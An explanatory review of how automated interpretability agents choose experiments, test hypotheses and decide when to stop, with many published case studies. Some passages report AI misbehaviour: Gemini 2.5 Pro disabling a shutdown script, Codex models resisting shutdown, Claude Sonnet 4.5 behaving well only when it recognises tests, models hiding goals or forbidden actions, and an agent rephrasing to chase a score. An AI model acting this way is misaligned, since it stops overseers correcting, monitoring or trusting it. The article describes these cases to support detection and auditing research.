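# How automated research agents choose their next experiments in open-ended interpretability work

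## What an interpretability research agent is and which choices it makes

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model, including where it stores a piece of information and which internal parts cause a given output. People have done most of this work by hand. An interpretability research agent is a language model that takes over some of it. The agent starts from a question about another model, writes and runs experiments with software tools, examines the results and picks the next experiment, often repeating this cycle many times. The software around the agent is called its scaffold, and consists of the loop that keeps it running and its tools, instructions and memory.

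Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to break neural networks down into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team's priorities are now closer to daily safety work. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) that a model does not put into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models did, so an overseer who only reads a model's text may miss more. Some models have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining these cases often requires examining the model's internal workings.

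The speaker in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and a researcher can check many claims by altering the model and watching what changes.

### The parts of a model and the basic experiments

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then revises that list. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) take the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and translate it back into tokens. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, so information about the tower's location is present at that point, before the last layer has produced a prediction.

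Attention heads move information between token positions. For each token, a head gives weights to that token and the ones before it, and carries over information from those with high weight. A "previous-token head", for instance, puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one.

Layers also contain neurons, single units whose activation is one number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to describe. Researchers therefore train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation h as a sum:

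h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each z is a strength of zero or more. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. The directions are SAE features, and many of them match a recognisable concept. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of how the interpretability company Goodfire uses agents, gives an example from Evo 2, a model of DNA. Feature 2812 in that model is active on stretches of a genome that contain ribosomal RNA.

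Steering adds a direction d to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αd, where α sets the strength. The researcher then compares the output with and without the addition. In one of Goodfire's cases, an agent took the difference between an image generator's activations for smiling and frowning faces and injected it into new images.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation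 was enough to produce the answer. If it still answers "Rome", the information separating the two prompts is elsewhere.

Reading an activation shows what information it contains, while steering and patching test whether the model uses that information. An agent that never intervenes can correctly describe information in the activations that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

### From one-shot labels to agents that experiment

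Early automated systems did not choose experiments. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write explanations of the neurons in another language model, and Bricken and colleagues used Claude in a similar role. One-shot systems like these receive a fixed set of results, such as the texts on which a neuron is most active, and produce an explanation in a single pass. According to MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), these explanations rest on a limited set of inputs, are often imprecise, and are hypotheses that still need a causal test. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that explanation scores in the Bills study fell sharply as the model being studied grew.

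Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, let the language model pick its own inputs. They built a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions that imitate components of trained networks, each with a rule known to the graders but hidden from the agent. Their "automated interpretability agent", built on GPT-4, could only call the function and see the output.

One of the functions returned a value near 1 for words about road transport and near 0 for everything else. The agent first tried six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. In a second batch, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost nothing. The agent then suspected transport and tried eight more words, including "bus", which scored 0.98, "train", which scored 0.13, and "boat", which scored close to zero. It narrowed its guess to ground transport and tested five more vehicles. "Motorcycle" scored 0.95 and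 "helicopter" close to zero, and the agent gave "ground transportation vehicles" as its answer. That is nearly right, but trains also travel on the ground, so the low score for "train" already favoured road transport over ground transport. The agent never tried "tram" or "subway", which would have shown which of the two was correct.

The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the benchmark's functions. It often identified the general behaviour but missed local exceptions. It was particularly weak at choosing its first inputs. On functions that respond to a concept, the GPT-4 agent succeeded 56% of the time when it had to find its own starting words. A one-shot version reached 89%, but the researchers had given it ten words, two of them related to the hidden concept. On functions that map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, the agent scored 78% alone and the one-shot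 version 74%. An agent that began with supplied examples and then experimented reached 92%. Running its own experiments helped GPT-4 most on these mapping functions, once it had useful starting inputs.

The same MIT group then built MAIA, an agent that studies vision models. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write short Python programs that combine tools from a library. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one investigation, in which a user asks what a certain neuron in a vision model detects. MAIA first uses a tool to retrieve the real photographs that activate the neuron most, which show people in formal dress, with close-ups of chins and necks. It then proposes that the neuron could detect facial expressions, chins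 or neckties.

The photographs aren't enough to separate the three explanations, because a portrait of a man in a tie fits all of them. So MAIA generates and edits images to test each explanation separately. In one experiment, it adds a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's response increases. The face was present before and after the edit, which suggests that the neuron responds to the neckwear. The expression or chin might still contribute, and one edited picture is weak evidence. MAIA can then place the same object in different settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the response depends on the setting. It can also have a new instance of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describe the images, so that the favoured hypothesis doesn't bias the description. MAIA's final answer consists of a description and a short label.

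Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's labels on artificial neurons with known behaviour. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to that of MILAN, an older one-shot system, in 73% of comparisons, and preferred it to a human expert's label in 53%. Removing either the real photographs or the generated images made MAIA less accurate. In a more practical test, MAIA examined 50 neurons in a dog-breed classifier that had come to rely on backgrounds, and selected 22 that seemed to track the breed itself. A classifier retrained on those 22 reached 83.7% accuracy when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original. MAIA still needed human supervision because it sometimes wrongly confirmed its first idea or drew conclusions from very few images.

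Later comparisons have had conflicting results on whether an agent produces better explanations when it runs its own experiments. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports an improvement over one-shot labels on Google's Gemma-2 models, whereas Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that their agent performed about as well as a one-shot system. Iteration lets an agent correct itself, but whether it does depends on what it chooses to test and how it interprets the results.

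### The choices in an investigation

The loop has changed little since 2023. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HyVE, an agent that explains circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. For each component, HyVE gathers observations, proposes a hypothesis, writes down which results would support or refute it, and runs the intervention. HyVE adds any refuted hypothesis to the instructions for its next attempt. With strong language models, the first hypothesis usually fitted the observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed, or hypotheses that the agent never resolved.

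MAIA also remains in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses it to label concepts in vision models, with a scaffold that makes some decisions for the agent. The instructions call for small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time, and after 25 rounds the scaffold instructs the agent to conclude.

Seven choices recur in all these systems. The table sets each one beside an example of how a particular system handles it.

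| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The question | What to find out, and about which part of the model | In Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions ask which concept a function responds to |
| The candidate explanations | What could account for the results so far | HyVE proposes one hypothesis at a time and keeps a record of the refuted ones |
| The next test | Which inputs or interventions to try | MAIA edits an image to add or replace a single object |
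| The tool | How to carry out the test | HyVE can call ready-made functions for patching or write its own code |
| The reading of the result | What the outcome means for each explanation | HyVE must return a verdict of supported or refuted |
| Whether to continue | Whether to pursue the present line of work or drop it | After a refutation, HyVE returns to the hypothesis stage |
| When to stop | Whether the answer is good enough to report | *AnyBottle* has MAIA stop when confident, and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds |

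People or scaffolds often fix some of these choices in advance, and anyone judging an agent needs to know which ones. If MAIA draws a conclusion from three images under the *AnyBottle* instructions, the preference for small experiments came from the scaffold, but the agent decided not to run another batch. Agents can also differ in the tools they use. Most interpretability methods can be given to an agent as functions to call, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field. But an agent can also work from a model's outward behaviour alone, and current tools for looking inside models have not given agents a clear advantage.

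### What makes an investigation open-ended

An investigation is open-ended when no score tells the agent that it is done and nobody has supplied the set of possible explanations.

A coding agent can work until every test in a suite passes, but Goodfire's researchers found no equivalent in their own work. Their agents had trouble telling when an experiment was complete and whether its result was correct, and had no rule for when to accept a negative result or try another approach. In one trial, the team gave an agent access to Evo 2, an SAE and the *E. coli* genome, and asked for "interesting" features related to known biology. It found several, including the ribosomal RNA feature. The researchers could tell this was a good find because they and their collaborators had already found the feature, but the agent didn't have that earlier result to compare against.

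The lack of a complete list of explanations causes a separate difficulty. With such a list, an agent could rule out candidates until one remained. Without it, the last surviving explanation may only be the best of a poor set. If an agent considers only expressions, chins and neckties, ruling out the first two doesn't show that a neuron responds to neckties. Khan and colleagues had a list of five component roles for grading, but withheld it until HyVE had finished its hypotheses, since seeing it earlier would have tied the agent's reasoning to the available labels. Some benchmarks do give agents a complete list of possible answers. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, for example, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) ask agents to pick one feature from a dictionary of 131,072.

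Improving a fixed metric is a different job from open-ended interpretability, even when the subject is safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes and checks the result against public safety benchmarks. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Such an agent still needs good ideas, but benchmark scores determine whether an idea worked. Some interpretability work also optimizes fixed metrics. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent designs prediction models that are both accurate and easy for a language model to simulate. Both qualities are scored, and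 the loop ends when the scores reach a balance the user specified.

An investigation is still open-ended for the agent when the answer key is hidden from it. Schwettmann and colleagues could grade every description in their benchmark, but the agent never saw a grade while it worked. One of their numeric functions stays near 9.7, drops steeply and then stays near 0.7. The agent sensibly measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs put most of the drop between 5 and 7. It then reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0, and wrote code to match. An agent improving a fixed metric would have seen its error shrink as soon as it moved the drop toward the correct range. This agent got no such feedback and stopped, even though its own measurements contradicted its description.

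## Turning a safety goal into a research question

Without a score to aim for, an agent needs some other reason to study one thing about a model rather than another. Safety teams usually start from a broad worry, such as whether a model only behaves well during tests, and no single experiment settles that. Backchaining gets from the worry to an experiment by reasoning backward from the outcome the team wants. It has five steps:

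1. Name the safety outcome.
2. Name the decision that a better understanding of the model would change.
3. Choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task that stands in for the outcome and that someone can attempt today.
4. Pick the simplest method that might work on that task.
5. Say in advance which result would end the work.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count interpretability work as actionable only if it guides decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that concern something outside interpretability. Delaying a model's release would qualify, but choosing a better sparse autoencoder for the next interpretability paper would not. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues still want exploratory work to continue.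 Early research on how a model's layers store information came with no recommended action, but it helped others develop methods for editing what a model knows.

### The case for working backward

The other steps follow Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his colleagues published in December 2025. The team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to problems that people need to solve to get a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. A project starts with a "theory of change", an account of how the work could help. From this the researchers pick a "North Star", a smaller goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. They then choose a proxy task, because the models that worry them most don't exist yet. The task is good enough if success on it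 would convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

The team's main cautionary example is its own work on SAEs. For part of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reproduce a model's activations with only a few active features. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to go before SAEs became useful. Nanda says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and this was mostly false. SAEs did help when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. The team then cut back its SAE research.

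Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the main success story. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The result mattered because a company that believed the 0% figure might have released the model with too little caution. The method needed only one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. However, the subtracted direction may also have carried some concept related to misalignment,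 in which case steering might have produced the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this but says researchers have to check for it.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes a case where the decision is especially clear. A model inserts a security vulnerability into important monitoring code, and its developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused. They should raise the alarm and look for a thorough fix if it was scheming, but a smaller correction will do if it was confused.

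The team tried an easier version of this problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro. While the model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, a message warned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers started with the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning. In it, the model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini complied every time. The team didn't go on to examine the model's activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain the behaviour in models other than Gemini.

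### How much room to leave for curiosity

Google DeepMind lets researchers begin an exploratory project by following their curiosity, without a proxy task. They choose a setting where discoveries could matter for several reasons, such as one where deployed models behave badly. They also set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and step back every few days to ask whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would show the finding is real. Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is enough, but the effect should be on the model's behaviour and not just on another interpretability measure. If they can't find such a task, the team advises them to move on or to extend the project once with a new time limit.

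One project of this kind compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, with the base model it was trained from. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue sensibly after "Wait" but was poor at choosing when to write it. The researchers then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to turn back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had not planned this experiment at the start, but it was a good test of the explanation that the base model's weakness lay in choosing when to turn back.

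Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores even more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the assistant persona, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have made no progress if it had started with proxy tasks. It thinks the group can work with looser limits because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement about which leads to follow.

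### The dispute over fixed goals

Commenting on the post, a researcher named Richard objects that theories of change steer people away from important science. He argues that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the biggest breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories. Requiring the work to have an impact within ten years would have made things worse.

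*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar argument from the history of the telescope. Galileo first showed the Venetian Senate that his telescope could pick out distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo had hoped to shed light on the great debates of his time. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others and added to his account the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The revised example supports starting from a major scientific question, even one with no practical use, more than it supports following whatever looks interesting.

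The post acknowledges in an appendix that this objection may be right. It supports some undirected research, though its coauthors disagree about how much. Its claim is about what the next researcher should do. Many researchers find curiosity-driven work the most appealing, so the post argues that the field probably has too much of it already. It also describes the two-week limit as a check-in, after which a team can keep the same hard problem and try another approach. Another commenter defended the post by arguing that most progress in the world is incremental. Richard replied that incremental engineering can reduce the risk but depends on luck, and that he prefers principled approaches where researchers would know in advance that they had succeeded.

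Evidence could settle parts of this dispute. To learn what time limits cause it to miss, a lab could continue a random sample of the projects it would otherwise drop and count how many later produce something useful. So far the two sides have mostly offered selected successes and failures, which can't show how often either strategy works.

Evidence could also settle whether methods that work on today's models will work on later ones. In prefilling, for example, a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer and lets the model continue. One commenter expects this to fail on more capable models that look for it. Researchers could test that prediction now on a model they have made aware of prefilling.

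The prospects for full understanding are partly measurable too. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. His team has found circuits that are orders of magnitude simpler than a well-known one from 2022 for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, though it did so in new models trained to be interpretable. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures. He also worries that a fix nobody understands could stop working without warning once models change.

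Other parts of the dispute depend on values. Google DeepMind assumes that making AGI go well is the main priority and that the work should be useful within about ten years. Someone who values scientific understanding for its own sake can accept all the evidence and still choose different projects.

The advice also needs adjusting for agents. The claim that researchers do too much curiosity-driven work is based on human tastes and incentives, which agents may not share. The two-week limit is also long for an agent that can run an experiment in minutes, and the team says the limit should depend on how long experiments take and what they cost.

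### From "could this model be hiding a goal?" to a first experiment

Suppose a company is about to release a model and worries that it has a hidden goal. The company wants to catch such a model before anyone relies on it, and must decide whether to release this one. It can't use this model to find out which detection methods work, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden goal. Google DeepMind suggests a proxy task in which one group trains a model to have a known goal, and researchers or agents who don't know the goal try to discover it. *AuditBench* (2026) uses a similar setup, in which an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates models with hidden behaviours, using tools that vary the prompts or that read and alter the models' activations.

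Suppose the planted goal is to push one company's products. The agent can try prefilling first because it takes little compute. It begins the model's answer with "My secret plan is", lets the model finish, and repeats this 50 times. It does the same with a clean copy without the planted goal, since almost any model will invent a plan if it has to complete that sentence. Another language model then lists the goals in all 100 answers without being told which model wrote them. If the same company comes up in 20 answers from the planted model and in none from the clean copy, the agent has a candidate. It can check the candidate by asking both models ordinary shopping questions. If the two sets of answers look alike, the agent tries the method that takes the next least compute, such as steering.

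The team should also decide when to stop. It might stop once a method identifies the right goal in nine out of ten models with planted goals and reports no goal in ten models without them, or once the budget runs out. If the method succeeds, the team could then try it on the model awaiting release. Finding no hidden goal in that model would be only weak evidence that it has none, since a real hidden goal could be harder to draw out than a planted one.

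The proxy task can also be too easy. In an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, the investigators had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and Google DeepMind notes that some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. An agent should therefore see the planted model's training data only if it would also have the training data of the model awaiting release.

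The table compares this investigation with another question that an agent might ask about the same planted model.

| Step | Could this model be hiding a goal? | At which layer does the planted goal first appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety outcome | Catch a model with a concealed goal before release | None |
| Decision | Release the model or hold it back | None, because the company would do the same whether the answer was layer 10 or layer 30 |
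| Proxy task | Discover a goal that someone else planted | None, because there is no outcome for a task to stand in for |
| Simplest method | Prefill answers and compare them with a clean copy's | Train a simple classifier on each layer's activations |
| Result that ends the work | The right goal in nine of ten planted models and no false reports on ten clean ones | A layer number, though nothing depends on how accurate it is |

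The layer question is interesting because its answer could show how a network builds up a representation of a goal, and an agent could answer it with a simple graph. The answer would also be useful to engineers who had to choose which layer a single-layer monitor should read.

### What an agent needs to know

To tell these two questions apart, an agent needs facts it can't get from the model it is studying. It has to know who will use the answer, what options they have, what evidence would change their minds, when they must decide, and which simple methods have already failed. Human researchers can pick up much of this background from coworkers, but agents often receive a ready-made question without it, as in Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark. The background can affect results as well as priorities. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor draws out of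 a model can depend on the context the auditor receives.

A user's question can supply the missing context. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez from January 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who asks why a medical model advised against surgery. An agent turns the question into rival hypotheses. The patient's age may have directly made the model less likely to recommend surgery, or it may have activated a more general representation of risk. The agent then looks for cases that separate the two, such as a young patient with many risk factors. The difference matters because a correction aimed at age could accidentally remove the model's legitimate assessment of risk. If the doctor says that the model gives age too much weight, the agent can ask how much weight would be right before it changes the model.

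Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch the model's mistakes without making them suspicious of correct answers. The agenda is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that the full system works. It may also be harder to apply to hidden goals. A doctor who knows the patient can recognise a false assumption, but a safety team may have no comparable knowledge of what a model is hiding. Barez therefore proposes tests on models with planted faults.

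The medical example also shows why the final result should measure what the user will base a decision on. In one version, the doctor asks the agent to remove the influence of a patient's hair colour. The agent changes the medical model until a second model, which reads its activations, no longer reports that hair colour matters. The agent then uses the second model to check the fix. The medical model could pass this check even if the change had only hidden the influence from the second model. Barez also calls for testing the corrected behaviour on a range of patients. Passing those tests is a better reason to stop, because the doctor will act on the medical model's recommendation.

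Even a well-briefed agent can end up working on a proxy task that no longer serves its purpose. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* criticises the pragmatic approach for not explaining how a researcher would notice this. Google DeepMind does recommend that researchers regularly look for ways in which success on a proxy could fail to serve the goal. Its example is a lie detector that only catches open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception. An agent that knows only the benchmark has no reason to look for this problem, but if it also knows that the goal is to catch strategic deception, it can test the detector on lies that the model never admits to. It may not do this without a reminder.

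## Producing competing explanations after the first results

An agent's first results usually fit more than one explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits both phrases and gets a high score, although it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds interpretability tools, explains why one common scoring method allows this. A language model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A model that predicts activity on every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

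An agent might first explain a feature as responding to the word "stop." It is less likely to settle on this explanation if it also considers that the feature might need a negation before the word, and then tests a text for which the two explanations lead to different predictions. Several recent systems make the agent work this way.

### Refining an explanation with matched prompts

InterpAgent, which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando present in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, has one loop for refining explanations and another for finding features to explain. The refining loop starts from a user's suggestion, an existing label or the texts that activate the feature most. Each round then has four steps:

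1. For each explanation, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't.
2. It runs all 24 through the model and records the activations.
3. It scores each explanation on seven measures and orders the explanations by their average rank.
4. It looks at the weakest measures and the failed predictions, and writes revisions that have to differ from earlier attempts.

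Only two of the seven measures use the activations directly. One is a significance test, and the other is Cohen's d, the size of the gap between the two sets of prompts:

d = (mean activation on predicted prompts − mean activation on controls) / standard deviation

The other five rely on a language model or on text similarity. In "detection", for example, a language model reads the explanation and predicts which of several unlabelled texts activate the feature. A poor detection score means the explanation is probably too broad. In "fuzzing", the language model judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature, and a poor score suggests that the explanation describes an irrelevant cue.

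For one feature in a Gemma-2 model, the one-shot label described knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting but omitted that the texts were in informal French. All of InterpAgent's revisions added this detail, and the best one raised Cohen's d from 0 to 2.53.

The revisions also show how little the candidates can differ. All four mention both French and technology, so ranking them can't show whether technology matters. An informal French message about dinner would test that. Another revision used almost the same words as the best one but got a d of −0.72, meaning its predicted prompts activated the feature less than the controls did. The wording is too similar to explain that gap, so the particular prompts the agent wrote probably caused it.

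When two explanations with different meanings both score well and neither beats the other on every measure, InterpAgent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. It did this for a feature whose leading explanations were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research. Two explanations can both be true of one feature, so an agent shouldn't assume that support for one counts against the other.

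*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a deliberately broad explanation, splits it into narrower ones that each state a single condition a test could refute, and merges the duplicates. It then refines each remaining explanation separately. Refinement raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, with gains levelling off after about five rounds. However, refinement never changed the number of explanations, so a concept that the first draft missed would stay missing.

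### Finding features to explain

The refining loop needs a feature, but a user may have only a topic, such as Spanish. InterpAgent's other loop takes prompts labelled by group, such as language, and measures every feature's activation on each prompt. It compresses these measurements, then links each prompt to the 15 prompts with the most similar activations. A standard algorithm divides the resulting neighbour graph into clusters of closely connected prompts. If the Spanish prompts end up together, the activations carry information about the language.

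The agent then tests whether each feature's activations tend to be higher in one group than in the rest. It corrects for the large number of features tested and drops small differences. A language model reviews the remaining candidates. In the search for features of Semitic languages, the model kept six of 3,394 candidates.

On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the clusters matched the true languages with a score of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. K-means, a common clustering method, scored 0.12. The graph needs a lot of data, though. With 17 languages and 200 prompts per language instead of 500, the score fell to about 0.03.

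The choice of prompt groups also limits what the agent can find. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the same search on a small code model in which earlier researchers had identified four neurons that help close quotation marks. Finding them by hand had taken about a day. InterpAgent found two of the four in under two minutes. One of the neurons it missed is active on both single and double quotes, and it didn't stand out because the prompt groups separated the two.

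A candidate from the search goes to the refining loop for an explanation, and the agent can also test the candidate by steering. When the agent strengthened one feature that it had interpreted as Spanish language and culture, the model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. This change supports the explanation more directly than a high detection score, but by default InterpAgent leaves steering results out of its ranking.

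### Does revision beat a single attempt?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a language model's one-shot explanation of each feature with up to four revisions from the same model. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one original, a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Gemini and Claude were close to that level and GPT-4o mini was below it, so the win rates don't show that a typical revision was better than the original. Generating five candidates and keeping the best may still help. With GPT-4o mini, this cost less than a cent per feature, about 34 times the cost of a single attempt.

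*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of a gain from competing explanations. Its agent, built on GPT-5, writes several explanations of a feature from the ten texts that activate it most. It then writes a test sentence for each explanation and decides whether to accept, reject or refine the explanation, or try a different sentence. The baseline, also using GPT-5, was the one-shot method of Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features.

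The researchers tested SAGE's explanations by having a language model use them to write new sentences that should activate the feature. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, 59% of these sentences activated it strongly, compared with 30% for the baseline. This test favours narrow explanations, because an explanation can score well by naming one word that always works. A second test, predicting activations on unseen texts, penalises explanations that miss part of what the feature responds to. On that test, the average correlation rose only from 0.64 for the baseline to 0.71 for SAGE.

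The benefit may be concentrated in difficult features. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), agents test their explanations on new texts and revise them after seeing the activations. On SAE features that are hard to interpret, the agents' prediction accuracy was 7.7% greater than that of existing automated methods, which typically try to explain a feature in one attempt. The agents also explained a feature that had puzzled the researchers, finding that it was active on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism.

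Parkhamchuk and Payne found no overall gain from using an agent to explain features, in experiments they described on the forum LessWrong. They first checked 50 one-shot explanations from Delphi, a widely used labelling library, and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven of the 19 described the input texts when the feature was about what the model would write next. The researchers then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 with tools meant to address these failures. On 27 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%.

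The most useful tool generated test texts in four ways:

- texts that should activate the feature
- texts that shouldn't
- pairs that differ only in the element under test
- texts designed to break the current explanation

In one case the agent wrote sentences about music videos to test a feature that seemed to respond to "video". The sentences didn't activate it, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

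Over a long run, the agent lost track of its early findings, and its final explanation drew mostly on the latest ones. Letting it save observations as it worked and retrieve them before writing its answer also consistently improved the result. The agent rarely used the steering tool, even though steering could have revealed the features that concern the model's output. The scoring didn't reward explanations of that kind.

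The scores may not reflect the quality of the explanations, which is another reason not to read too much into the near tie. Human experts, who could test prompts and steer the model, averaged only 67.6%. One expert's explanation, that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the experts' careful qualifications led the scoring language model to make mistakes, and that many SAE features have no clean one-sentence explanation. They considered the agent's explanations more readable than Delphi's, and better on some features that Delphi had got wrong. In several runs, however, the agent found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one.

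This result is consistent with Haklay and colleagues' earlier finding that their agent only matched a one-shot system. The evidence that revision improves explanations is strongest for features where a single attempt fails, and much weaker for features in general. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may revise better.

### How to recognise a shallow explanation

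A shallow explanation sounds informative but gives the agent nothing useful to test. It has at least one of these signs:

- It restates the observation. For one feature, Delphi spent 89 words listing days of the week and time ranges. The pattern was information about time in formal event announcements.
- It differs from its rivals only in wording. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent once rephrased an explanation 45 times in a row, chasing a 2% improvement in its score, without running another test. Adding more explanations at the start doesn't solve this. When Han and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 15, prediction accuracy went from 0.664 to 0.667, because the extra ones often repeated the others.
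- It forbids no result. "Function words in narrative text", an explanation from the LessWrong experiments, comes close. Nearly every sentence in a story contains words such as "the" and "of", so activity almost anywhere would fit.

Neuronpedia's label for one feature in the model Qwen3-4B was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but Han and colleagues found that the feature was active on "can't" and inactive on "won't" and "don't".

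A shallow explanation would be that the feature captures negative language in everyday English, especially contractions such as "can't". This fits all of those results. If the feature is inactive on "won't", "especially" leaves room for that. A testable explanation would be that the feature is active on the ending of "can't", and inactive on other negative contractions and on other ways of saying that something is impossible. Finding the feature active on a single "won't" or "cannot" would count against this explanation.

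The table adds a rival based on meaning, and shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | "can't" | "won't" | "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative language, especially contractions | Active or silent | Active or silent | Active or silent |
| Any contraction with "n't" | Active | Active | Silent |
| Any statement that something is impossible | Active | Silent | Active |
| The ending of "can't" only | Active | Silent | Silent |

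The result for "won't" rules out Neuronpedia's label, which was too broad but not shallow, because it made a clear prediction. The result fits both of the last two explanations, and testing "cannot" would distinguish between them. Only collecting more examples of "can't" would not have shown the agent which explanation was right.

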